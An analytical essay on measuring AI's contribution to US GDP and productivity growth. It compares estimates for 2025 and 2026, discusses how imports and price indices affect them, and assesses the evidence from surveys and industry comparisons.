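Sales of AI services enter the accounts in other ways. A personal ChatGPT subscription is consumption, and a foreign firm's use of an American data centre is an export. When OpenAI rents computing power to train a model, the cost can count as research and development, a form of investment. But when an American carmaker buys AI subscriptions for its staff, the bill is a cost of making cars, so GDP doesn't rise unless the carmaker produces more or the AI replaces something it used to import. A tally of AI spending in GDP therefore leaves out most of the business use that adoption surveys try to measure.

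Carpinelli and colleagues expect that within months AI services will add about as much to GDP as AI investment does. They calculate that a rack of advanced servers costs about $4.5 million to install and about $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. It pays for itself in about a year if customers use it at full capacity. The forecast also assumes that most of the services go to final users, but the researchers know of no data on this. That assumption becomes less reliable as more firms buy AI for their own work.

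The 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), the international rulebook for national economic statistics, will make AI somewhat easier to find in them. It was adopted on 10 June 2025 (UN Economic and Social Council, *System of National Accounts 2025*, 2025). The new rules make AI a subcategory of computer software, according to Strassner's presentation for the International Monetary Fund, *AI, Data, and the Update of the System of National Accounts*. They also treat data as a produced asset. The 2008 edition recognised databases but not the information in them (Singh, 2025).

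The new rules value AI software at its market price if a firm buys it, and at cost if the firm develops it for its own use. A model that costs $1 billion to develop in-house would count as about $1 billion of investment, however useful it turned out to be. The subcategory covers only software. Servers, buildings and power plants stay in their existing categories, so researchers will still have to estimate the size of the whole AI buildout.

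### Why the estimates for 2025 differ

The highest estimate comes from Harvard economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92% of the growth in the first half of 2025 to spending on information processing equipment and software, according to Gizmodo's *AI Added ‘Basically Zero’ to US Economic Growth Last Year*. That category is broad, and he did not subtract imports. Total growth was also weak, which makes any contribution look large as a share. On the figures available at the time, GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and grew at 3.8% in the second.

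Shares of growth can add up to more than 100% when some items subtract from growth, as imports did in this half-year. By Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, consumer spending contributed 0.4 points in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second, or about 66% of growth over the half-year, which together with Furman's 92% makes 158%. The 92% therefore doesn't mean that the rest of the economy produced only 8% of the growth.

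The share also changes when statisticians revise GDP. Brown (2026) reports in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that the latest figures show growth of 0.1% and 4% in those two quarters. If technology's contribution stayed the same, Furman's share would fall to about 72%.

Patro and Rubinton (2026), in *Tracking AI’s Contribution to GDP Growth*, a post for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, examine software, information processing equipment, research and development, and data centres. The 39% of growth that Gizmodo reports as their result for the third quarter of 2025 almost certainly covers the first nine months of the year, the period their abstract describes. GDP grew at 4.3% in the third quarter, so 39% of that would be 1.7 points. Information processing equipment and software added only 1.3 points to the growth of private fixed investment that quarter, or roughly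 0.2 points to GDP growth, since such investment is less than a fifth of GDP. Over the nine months, 39% of average growth is about one point, which is plausible for these categories before subtracting imports.

Carpinelli and colleagues found that subtracting imports cut technology investment's contribution to US growth in the first quarter of 2025 from over one percentage point to almost 0.3. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. They describe the total as around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their quarterly figures work out closer to 15%. According to Fortune (2026), the research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics attributes 0.3 points of the period's 2.5% average growth, or 12%, to AI-related sectors.

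Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said that AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025. His estimate covers the whole year, including the final quarter, when imports cancelled most of the gain. In that quarter, AI-related spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth and net imports of AI equipment subtracted 0.61, leaving 0.14, according to the Federal Reserve economists' figures reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*. Averaging the 0.14 points with Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for the first three quarters gives about 0.3 points for the year.

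A wider definition of AI imports could bring this figure closer to zero. Axios cites research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed, who found that AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Computer hardware accounted for only about half of these products. An estimate that subtracts only computer imports misses the rest, which included electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. After allowing for imports, the economists disagree about whether AI investment added nothing to growth in 2025 or a few tenths of a percentage point.

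Stockpiling makes the quarterly figures less reliable than the annual ones. If a company imports $60 billion of servers in March and installs them in June, the first-quarter accounts add $60 billion to inventories and subtract $60 billion of imports, so GDP doesn't change. But a researcher who ignores inventories and subtracts computer imports from computer investment would find that AI reduced first-quarter GDP by $60 billion and raised second-quarter GDP by the same amount. Something like this may have happened in early 2025, when companies rushed to import goods before new tariffs. Imports of computers and parts grew at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, compared with 104% for investment in computers.

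### The estimates for 2026

Axios reports that Federal Reserve economists estimate AI contributed 0.73 percentage points of the 2.1% US economic growth in the first quarter of 2026. This estimate subtracts 0.45 points for net imports of computers and parts, and would be about 1.2 points without that subtraction.

The 0.73 points are 35% of growth, but the share has changed with each revision. *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, gives the economists' estimate as 0.63 points, or 39% of growth, when GDP growth stood at 1.6%. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the accounts, has since raised its estimate of growth for the quarter to 2.5%, according to its *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). If AI's contribution is still 0.73 points, its share is now 29%.

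The method probably subtracts too little. Some imported computers go to households, so Soto and colleagues reduce the import figure using this weight:

weight = capital goods imports ÷ (capital goods imports + consumer goods imports)

The weight covers goods of all kinds, so imports of clothes and toys affect how many imported computers the calculation assigns to consumers. If most imported computers are servers for data centres, the weight is too low. With a hypothetical weight of 0.6, the full subtraction would be about 0.75 points instead of 0.45, and AI's contribution would fall from 0.73 points to about 0.43.

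Knightley applies three definitions of AI investment to the same data to show how much the choice matters. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, investment in all information processing equipment, software and data-centre construction accounted for 50% of growth. Counting only computers and software gave 44%, and subtracting net imports of computers and chips reduced this to 36%. He considers the last figure the fairest and rounds it down to about a third, because some of the spending is unrelated to AI.

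His result also depends on prices. The value of American technology imports tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, but chips also became much more expensive over that time. GDP growth measures volumes, so he had to choose a price index to remove the effect of rising prices. An index that rose faster would make the growth in import volumes look smaller and AI's contribution look larger.

Growth in the third quarter was much stronger, but AI's net contribution seems to have been small. BEA first estimated growth at 3.4%. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) noted that imports offset much of the AI investment and the main change from the previous quarter was a rise in inventories. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.3%.

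Software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA had new data on producer prices, according to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026). If software prices rose less than BEA first thought, the same spending bought more software, so measured growth was higher. Price revisions can therefore raise or lower AI's measured contribution to growth even when companies don't change their spending.

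BEA also raised its estimate of AI-related imports. Using the revised data, Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that computer and software investment added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. This calculation probably understates AI's contribution, because some imported chips go into other products and some may be part of the rise in inventories.

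| Estimate | Period | What counts as AI | Imports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furman | First half of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Not subtracted | 92% of growth |
| Patro and Rubinton | Probably first nine months of 2025 | The same, plus research and data centres | Apparently not subtracted | 39% |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | First nine months of 2025 | Information processing equipment, software | Computers and parts subtracted | 15–20% |
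| Goldman Sachs | All of 2025 | AI investment | Subtracted | "Basically zero" |
| Soto and colleagues | First quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres, power facilities | Part of net computer imports subtracted | 35%, or 29% on revised GDP |
| Knightley | Year to second quarter of 2026 | Computers, software, data centres | Net imports of computers and chips subtracted | 36% |
| Econbrowser | Third quarter of 2026 | Computers, software | Computers and chips subtracted | About zero |

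The estimates that ignore imports are not credible measures of how much AI investment added to US output. Those that account for imports suggest that it has added between zero and one percentage point to annual growth, with large swings from quarter to quarter.

### What would have happened without the boom

A growth contribution shows which entries in the accounts changed, but not how fast the economy would have grown without AI. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the same warning about its estimate that AI-related spending accounted for more than three-fifths of growth over five quarters.

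AI investment may have replaced other investment, an effect economists call crowding out. This can happen when AI companies compete with other firms for the same builders, chips or loans. For example, if AI investment contributed 0.7 percentage points to growth, but without it other companies would have added 0.3 points to growth by building workshops and buying machines, the boom raised growth by only 0.4 points.

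Business investment outside computers and software fell year on year for six quarters in a row, from the end of 2024 to the start of 2026, according to Knightley. In the last quarter of 2025, investment in computer and communications equipment rose by 61% while investment in other equipment fell by 17%, according to Pantheon. Baker (2026) reports in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers, and that computer prices, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

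Other causes could explain much of the decline. High mortgage rates hold back housing, deportations have reduced the supply of builders, and chip-factory construction fell after a government subsidy programme ended. Baker himself doubts the common view that AI borrowing caused most of the past year's rise in long-term interest rates. The evidence is strongest for chips, where AI demand has clearly raised prices for other buyers. Carollo and colleagues find that AI-linked price rises, including those for memory chips and possibly software, have been large enough to raise headline inflation.

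AI may also have raised growth in ways that investment figures leave out. Data-centre construction supports other local businesses because construction workers spend their wages. Spending on imported servers has much less of this effect. Rising share prices may matter more, because investors who feel richer tend to spend more.

Knightley estimates that American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT. He assumes that households spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar of wealth, which gives about $500 billion of extra spending in total, or $144 billion a year. This is about 0.44% of GDP, but it can't be added to the growth contributions in the table because it measures the level of spending, not its growth. If households spend the same extra amount every year, it raises growth only in the first year. Knightley also attributes the whole increase in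 wealth to AI, which overstates AI's effect.

Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) cites a study by Bigot and Espic, who attribute about half of 2025's 2% consumption growth to rising wealth. By the blog's calculation, GDP growth would fall by about two-thirds of a percentage point if household wealth stopped growing. That is more than most estimates of AI investment's contribution to GDP growth after subtracting imports. This wealth effect can be attributed to AI only to the extent that AI explains the rise in share prices, and some of those prices reflect profits that investors expect but companies have not yet earned.

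AI's contribution to growth in the national accounts overstates its effect if AI investment crowds out other spending, and understates it if AI leads to extra consumption. No one has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger.

### Why chip exporters grow when others use AI

The $60 billion of imported servers in the first example are another country's exports. If that country spends $20 billion on foreign parts to make them, its GDP rises by $40 billion, the same amount as American GDP. But $40 billion is about 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy and 5% of an $800 billion one. AI investment could therefore greatly increase the smaller country's growth even if no local firm used AI. Hatzius makes this point about Taiwan and South Korea, saying that much of the AI investment in the United States adds to their GDP.

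Trade records don't show clearly which countries benefit from American server imports. Carpinelli and colleagues find that these imports come largely from Mexico and Vietnam, but customs data record where a server arrives from, not where its most valuable parts originated. If a Mexican plant buys $50 billion of Asian chips and parts and sells $60 billion of finished servers, Mexico's GDP rises by only $10 billion. Some of the servers' value may be American, because Nvidia designs its chips in the United States. If the national accounts don't count all its income from that work as exports, they understate American GDP.

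When a country buys AI services from abroad, the payments count as imports. A French firm that pays for AI running on American servers adds to French GDP only if it produces more as a result or saves on other imports.

Growth is therefore a misleading way to compare how far AI has spread. South Korea exports memory chips to the AI industry and has one of the higher rates of AI use in Microsoft's data, so its growth could rise along with its adoption even if Korean firms gained nothing from using AI. To test whether adoption raises growth, a researcher would have to remove the effects of AI hardware exports and of building data centres that serve customers abroad.

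## Whether AI use shows up in productivity statistics

Data-centre construction adds to GDP, but AI can also make an economy richer by letting people produce more in the hours they work. If this is happening on a large scale, labour productivity (output per hour worked) should be growing faster.

American labour productivity has grown faster in recent years, and industries that use more AI have tended to gain more. But the speed-up began before ChatGPT existed, and most executives say AI has not changed productivity at their own firms.

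### How large an effect to expect

Workers' own estimates give a rough idea of the effect to look for. Bick and colleagues asked people who had used generative AI in the previous week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They counted "less than 1 hour" as zero and "more than 4 hours" as five, to keep the estimates low. American users saved 6.1% of their working hours on average, and 37.1% of workers had used AI that week:

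time saved = 37.1% of workers × 6.1% of their hours ≈ 2.3% of all hours

The average across the six European countries in the survey was 1.4%, ranging from 1.0% in France to 1.8% in the United Kingdom.

If American workers turned all the time AI saved them into extra output, labour productivity would be 2.3% higher than without AI. Spread over the roughly three years since ChatGPT's release, that is about 0.8 percentage points of growth a year.

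Forecasts of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 percentage points a year over the next decade to growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 points a year to labour productivity growth, then cut this to 1.0–1.2 points. BMO points out that Anthropic has a vested interest in optimism.

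Workers may misjudge how much time they save. Bick and colleagues compared workers' survey answers with eight experiments, in which AI raised productivity by between 5% and 96%. In one, software developers at three companies completed 26% more tasks, and in another, customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour. The researchers consider the survey answers broadly in line with these results, but almost any answer would fit such a wide range. Experimenters may also choose work where AI is most likely to help.

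Time savings add to productivity growth only while they are increasing. Harvard University's tracker estimated them at 2.1% of American working hours in August 2026, slightly below the 2.3% in the earlier survey. The samples differ, so the drop means little. But if time savings have levelled off, they contributed almost nothing to productivity growth in 2026, even though about 40% of workers use AI.

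### Why national figures can't settle the question

An effect of 0.8 points a year is smaller than some revisions to the official figures. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December, puts productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate of 4.9%, up from a first estimate of 3.6%. Nearly all of the revision came from the BEA's higher estimate of output, which partly reflected new data on software prices.

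Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes some of the noise. By this measure, productivity growth was revised up to 2.4%, from 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Even this smaller revision of 0.3 percentage points is more than a third of the effect that time savings could have.

Longer averages are more stable, but comparing them can wrongly credit AI with faster growth. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. The difference of 0.8 points coincidentally equals what the time savings could add if workers used them fully, but the current period began three years before ChatGPT's release. Growth of 2.3% is also close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, so new technology isn't needed to explain it.

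A rough formula shows how long it would take to detect an effect in national data alone:

years needed ≈ (2 × typical yearly fluctuation ÷ size of effect)²

If annual productivity growth typically differs from its trend by 1.5 percentage points (an assumed figure), an effect of 0.8 points would take about 14 years to detect. This estimate also assumes that economists know what the trend would have been without AI, which they do not.

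### How saved time can disappear

Workers can save time without producing more. Suppose AI saves an employee two hours a week, and she uses them to work at a slower pace or take longer breaks. Her output and recorded hours stay the same, so her measured productivity does too. She is better off, but the statistics do not include her extra leisure. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* warns that some estimates assume workers put all their saved time to productive use.

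Waiting for other people can also slow the work. If a committee meets only on Fridays, finishing a report on Tuesday instead of Thursday doesn't lead to an earlier decision. In a study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025), Eleanor Dillon and colleagues found that workers who used an AI tool spent three fewer hours a week on email, or 25% less. They seemed to finish documents somewhat faster, but spent about as much time in meetings as before. People can change how they write emails on their own, but they need others to agree before they can change meetings.

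Demand can also limit productivity gains. An accountant who prepares tax returns faster will complete more of them only if more clients come. Otherwise, productivity rises only if the firm cuts her hours or gives her other useful work.

In Denmark, AI chatbots have saved workers time without measurably changing their earnings or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found average time savings of 3% among users. A later version of the study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations to monthly administrative records. It found no effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and ruled out effects larger than 2%. Employers had instead reorganised work and added tasks such as overseeing AI.

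This study measures pay and hours, not output, so it doesn't prove that productivity stayed the same. Productivity could have risen without raising pay if employers kept the whole gain. The study does rule out the simplest way time savings could raise measured productivity, which is for people to do the same work in noticeably fewer paid hours. Any large gain would have to come from higher output.

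### Do industries that use more AI grow faster?

Comparing industries avoids some of the problems with national totals, because a recession or an interest-rate rise affects many industries at once. Bick and colleagues compared AI adoption with growth in output per worker in ten broad industries across 29 European countries:

yearly productivity growth = β × share of firms using AI + country effect + industry effect + error

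The country effect removes anything that raised growth in all of a country's industries, and the industry effect removes anything that raised an industry's growth across Europe. If Danish retailers used more AI than expected, for example, the regression tests whether their productivity also grew faster than growth in Denmark and in European retail would predict. A coefficient β of 0.1 means that 10 percentage points more adoption goes with one extra percentage point of productivity growth a year.

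The table gives the coefficients, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of finding a relationship at least this strong if none existed, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Period | All data | Without outliers | Without utilities | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | 0.025 (0.48) | 0.021 (0.54) | 0.010 (0.81) | 0.022 (0.58) |
| 2019–2024 | 0.100 (0.03) | 0.074 (0.06) | 0.048 (0.26) | 0.057 (0.13) |
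| 2022–2024 | 0.259 (0.01) | 0.108 (0.01) | 0.146 (0.01) | 0.124 (0.002) |

The period from 2015 to 2019 serves as a placebo test. Generative AI was not yet in general use, so a strong relationship would suggest that industries with high adoption in 2025 were already growing faster. Bick and colleagues found only a weak relationship, which could easily be due to chance. The coefficient for 2019–2024 is larger, but it loses statistical significance when they leave out utilities, where productivity is especially volatile. The results for 2022–2024 are significant in every version.

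The timing gives some support to AI as the cause. In the full data, industries with adoption 10 percentage points higher tended to grow about 5 points more over the whole period from 2019 to 2024, and also about 5 points more from 2022 to 2024 alone. Their advantage therefore seems to have arisen almost entirely after 2022.

But the size of the relationship depends heavily on 25 observations in which productivity rose or fell by more than 10% a year. Removing them cuts the 2022–2024 coefficient from 0.259 to 0.108. The placebo test is also weaker than it looks, because its margin of error allows a coefficient of up to about 0.09 for 2015–2019, nearly as large as the main result for 2019–2024.

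The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. The regression uses adoption rates from 2025 to explain growth through 2024, when only 14% of European firms used AI. Industries that had just done well may have had more money to spend on new software. Bick and colleagues stress that their results do not establish causality.

Across US industries, the correlation between workers' AI use and the change in productivity growth from its pre-pandemic trend was 0.46 for the period from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025. An industry with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher gained an extra 1.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year relative to its trend, or 2.9 points in total.

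Time savings would explain only about a fifth of the 2.9 points. If 10 more workers in every 100 use AI and each saves 6.1% of their hours, the total saving is about 0.6% of hours. AI may also help in ways that workers don't count as saved time, such as by improving products, but the industries that adopted AI more probably gained for other reasons as well.

Two other American comparisons give weaker results. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) used the BTOS to measure adoption in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin. Differences in AI use accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, but only 3% of the variation in how much industries' contributions to national growth had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, even though manufacturing used AI less.

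The University of Chicago economist Chad Syverson also found a positive relationship between AI adoption and a pickup in industries' contributions to productivity growth, but it was too weak to rule out chance. Retail is the main exception, with a large productivity gain and little AI use. Excluding it more than doubles the strength of the relationship, though Syverson admits that dropping the worst-fitting case is statistically risky.

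These studies may disagree partly because they measure AI use differently. Bick and colleagues used workers' reports for the United States, while the others used firms' answers to the BTOS. The two surveys can give very different results for the same industry.

### The information sector

Productivity growth has been most striking in the information sector, which also has one of the highest rates of AI use. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), output per worker in the sector rose 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% in the whole economy.

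The sector's growth has averaged 7.7% a year since 2010, so only about six points of the 13.7% are above that average. If the sector produces 5% of GDP (an assumed share), those six points would add about 0.3 points to national productivity growth, which is substantial for a sector with 1.8% of employment.

But the sector's growth may come from selling AI as well as from using it. The sector includes data processing and data centres, which need few staff. When a company installs servers and rents them out, its output per worker can rise sharply even if its employees don't use AI tools. To separate the effects of selling and using AI, the St. Louis Fed would need to compare data centres with businesses such as publishers, which mostly use AI rather than supply it.

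### Signs that AI has added little so far

Carollo and colleagues surveyed the evidence and concluded that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appears small so far, and that the recent pickup is probably due to factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still expect large and lasting effects later.

The timing supports their view of the pickup. According to Syverson, productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with about 1.5% in the 2010s. AI could have helped to sustain the faster growth, but it can't have started it, because ChatGPT didn't appear until November 2022 and firms took longer still to adopt it. Around the time growth picked up, Americans were also starting more businesses and changing jobs more often, which can move workers into more productive firms.

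Economists can also ask whether workers have become more productive because they have more equipment. Leaving aside changes in workers' skills:

labour productivity growth = TFP growth + capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour

Data centres add to capital per hour worked, which can raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity (TFP). If lawyers and engineers get more out of AI than it costs to provide, the gain should appear in TFP. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) finds that labour productivity has grown faster than TFP since 2022. Its statistical model puts the probability that the United States is in a period of high productivity growth at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on TFP.

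This pattern fits an economy that has invested heavily in equipment but has not yet gained much from using it. However, Syverson writes that TFP has followed the same pattern as labour productivity. The San Francisco Fed adjusts its measure for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, which may explain the difference.

Executives report even less effect than the national data might suggest. In the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 89% said AI had made no difference to their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. This need not contradict workers' reports of saving time. Inflation and ordinary changes in demand can move sales per employee by far more than 2%, so an executive could easily miss an effect of that size.

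The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about 0.5 points a year. They expect output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so roughly half the gain would come from employing fewer people. American executives expect a productivity gain of 2.25%, or 0.75 points a year, which is almost the same as the rate implied by workers' reported time savings so far.

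In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) asked 734 American finance executives how much AI had changed revenue and employment in 2025. The answers implied that AI had already raised revenue per worker by about 0.6%. When executives estimated the change in output per worker directly, they gave higher figures, averaging 1.7% at small firms and 2.1% at large ones.

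Baslandze and colleagues suggest that revenue falls short of executives' direct estimates because the extra revenue has yet to arrive and because revenue does not reflect better quality. Executives may also be too optimistic. Revenue should catch up with their estimates over the next year or two if the gap is due to delay, but not if it is due to optimism.

Economists at the St. Louis Fed analyzed about 490,000 transcripts of company earnings calls, as Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Fed study*. About 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity were about future gains, and this share has been steady since 2023. If companies' earlier forecasts were coming true, more of these sentences should by now be about gains already made.

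### The computer paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s, when it rose to nearly 3% a year for about a decade. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted an updated version from Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data."

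Computers eventually raised productivity, but the change was hard to recognise at first. When the San Francisco Fed reran its model using only data up to 1997, the estimated probability of a high-growth period was rising, but the results did not show with any certainty that one had begun. As now, labour productivity gave a stronger signal than TFP.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, give another reason to expect later gains. They see suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research cheaper. Such an invention could raise growth for many years, but only as new discoveries turn into products.

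The computer paradox shows that productivity gains can be delayed, but it doesn't show that AI will produce them. People remember the paradox because computers eventually raised productivity, and there is no similarly famous example of a technology that never did. A disappointing technology would also have had weak productivity statistics in its early years.

If the delay comes from the time it takes to reorganise work, firms that have already reorganised should show larger productivity gains. Economists could compare them with similar firms that bought AI at the same time but kept their old routines. If the gains still did not differ after several years, reorganisation would be a poor explanation for the delay. Aakash Kalyani, one of the St. Louis Fed economists, says that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread. Without such a test, optimists could use that timescale to explain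 away almost any result until the 2040s.

### The productivity J-curve

Syverson developed the idea of the productivity J-curve with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. To benefit from a new technology, firms have to train staff and redesign their processes. This work is a form of investment, but national accounts mostly treat it as an ordinary cost.

Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit of output. It assigns five of them to redesign its processes for AI, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity drops by 5%. If statisticians counted the new processes as an investment worth five units, productivity would be unchanged. Later, all 100 employees return to production and make 108 units. Measured productivity is now 8% above its starting point, but part of that gain is the return on the earlier, unrecorded investment. The statistics understate productivity at first and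 overstate it later, which gives the curve its J shape.

Syverson and his co-authors found that for other technologies the pessimistic phase could last well over a decade, with a total error of more than 10%. A theory that allows such a long delay needs evidence beyond the productivity figures.

To hide a gain of 2.3% completely, the unrecorded investment would have to have grown by 2.3% of output, or about $3,450 per worker if each produces $150,000 a year (an assumed round figure). In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, the median small firm expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $258. Staff time spent on reorganisation could cost far more than the AI itself, but to hide the gain it would have to cost roughly ten times as much.

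Firms could report how many hours their staff spend on AI training and redesign. If the total were small, the J-curve could hide only a small gain. There would also be evidence against the theory if firms' measured productivity did not rise after they finished this work.

Measured American productivity grew 2.4% over the past year, so there is no slump to explain. If AI investment is depressing the figures, as the J-curve implies, true productivity must be growing even faster. That is possible, but the J-curve can't explain why growth sped up before the investment began.

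### Free services and better quality

GDP measures what people pay for, so it mostly misses the value of a free chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday. If a free chatbot replaces a paid service, such as translation, GDP may fall.

This gap in the statistics matters much less for AI use at work. When a firm uses a free chatbot to produce more goods or cut its costs, the benefit appears in its own output. Free services therefore can't explain a lack of productivity gains at firms that sell goods and services at normal prices.

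Economists can estimate the consumer benefit missing from the statistics by asking people how much money they would accept to give up AI for a month, and paying some of them to do it. If 125 million Americans each valued free AI at $20 a month (both invented figures), the total would be $30 billion a year, or 0.1% of a $30 trillion economy, which would rule out a large unmeasured gain to consumers.

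Productivity gains inside firms can also go unmeasured when they take the form of better quality. A consultant who uses AI to write a better report in the same time, for the same fee, has become more productive, but her firm's revenue is unchanged. In two experiments reviewed by Bick and colleagues, AI raised the quality of professionals' writing by 18% and the quality of consultants' work by 40%.

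Productivity statistics can also miss declines in quality. The consultants' work got worse on tasks outside the AI's abilities, and a firm that charges the same for worse work appears as productive as before. Researchers could check for hidden improvements by tracking software faults, diagnostic errors, customer complaints and the share of work that needs correcting. If these do not improve more at firms that use AI than at similar firms that do not, hidden quality improvements are not a good explanation for the missing productivity gains.

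### Price indices

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing sales by a price index. If the index understates a fall in prices, the statistics understate the growth in output. Suppose a translation agency uses AI to translate twice as many words at half the price. Its revenue is unchanged and its real output has doubled. But if the price index for translation falls by only 20%, the statistics show output rising by 25%.

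This example helps assess an argument by Serdar Ozkan of the St. Louis Fed that AI may be making some products so abundant that they lose value. Lichtenberg concludes that falling prices then cancel the productivity gain. They do if output is measured by revenue, but not if it is measured in real terms with an accurate price index.

A price index that ignores improvements in quality can greatly understate how much prices have fallen. Baily and colleagues compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that can do 50 times as many calculations per second. An index that compared only the two prices would show a fall of 14%, but the price of a given amount of computing fell by 98%.

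AI features in ordinary software create a similar problem. Carollo and colleagues suggest that part of the recent rise in software prices may reflect these features. If a supplier adds an AI assistant and charges 10% more, statisticians must decide how much of the increase is inflation and how much pays for a better product. Treating all of it as inflation could understate the supplier's output. But when another firm uses up the software in production, the same error overstates that firm's contribution to national output, so the two errors roughly cancel in the total.

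Researchers could test for missed price falls by collecting quotes for fixed jobs, such as translating 1,000 words or building a simple website, and comparing them with the official index. If the quotes have not fallen faster than the index, errors in the index are not hiding a productivity gain. To hide an effect of AI, the errors must also have grown since 2022. Price indices were imperfect long before then, and an error of constant size does not affect whether measured growth speeds up.

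### Separating AI from other causes

Even if productivity growth stays high and the measurements are accurate, AI may not be the reason. Firms often delay hiring early in a recovery and get more work out of existing staff, which also raises productivity. Remote work is especially hard to separate from AI, because the office jobs people can do from home are often the ones where AI is most useful. Researchers comparing industries could easily attribute the effects of fewer commutes and cheaper offices to AI.

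Changes in the mix of industries can raise average productivity without any worker becoming more productive. Suppose half of all hours are in an industry that produces $50 an hour and half in one that produces $100. The average is $75. If 5% of all hours move to the second industry, the average rises to $77.50, a 3.3% increase, which is more than the gain implied by AI time savings. The same thing can happen within an industry if its least productive firms close or employers hire fewer beginners.

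Records of individual firms from before and after they adopted AI would help with all these problems. With them, researchers could calculate:

effect of AI = change in adopters' productivity − change in similar non-adopters' productivity

If productivity rose by 5% at adopters and 3% at similar non-adopters, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. A recession or boom that affected both groups equally would not change the estimate. Researchers would account for remote work by comparing firms whose staff worked from home equally often before ChatGPT's release and in each year since. Following the same firms also keeps shifts between industries from distorting the estimate, and payroll records would show whether a firm's workforce had changed.

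Comparing the productivity of AI adopters and non-adopters would isolate AI's effect only if the two groups were on similar paths beforehand. Yotzov and colleagues find that more productive firms are more likely to use AI, so a simple comparison would count advantages they already had as effects of AI. A fairer test would use accidental differences in timing, such as when a company gives some offices AI licences six months before others. Choosing at random which offices go first would be better still.

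Much of this information may already exist in separate files. The Census Bureau has firms' answers on AI use, and tax and payroll agencies have records of sales and staff. Humlum and Vestergaard have linked surveys of AI use to administrative records. A similar study of output would need firms' sales, hours and prices, or physical measures such as the number of insurance claims processed.

Even a convincing result for individual firms might not apply to the whole economy. If an advertising agency uses AI to win clients from its rivals, its sales per employee rise and theirs fall. Comparing the agencies would show a large benefit from AI even if together they produced no more than before. Researchers would also need to compare whole industries or local markets where AI spread early with similar ones where it spread late.

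## What a fair comparison between countries would require

Linked firm records could show how AI affects productivity within one country. Comparing countries also requires adoption rates that measure the same thing in each country, which the official rates do not. A fair comparison would need agreement on eight features.

| Feature | What countries would have to share | A problem in existing data |
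|---|---|---|
| Definition | One rule on what counts as AI, including AI inside other software | Some respondents count search summaries and others do not |
| Question | The same wording and examples, carefully translated | New wording took the American rate from about 10% to 17.3% |
| Reference period | The same stretch of time | Two weeks in the United States, "current use" in Europe |
| Respondent | The same kind of person in each firm | American executives report far more use than BTOS respondents |
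| Coverage | The same industries and smallest firm size | The Dutch rate for 2025 is 34% or 18%, depending on the cut-off |
| Weighting | Both firm-weighted and employment-weighted rates | The American rate is 18% or 32% |
| Intensity | A measure of how much adopters use AI | One question to a chatbot can count the same as daily use |
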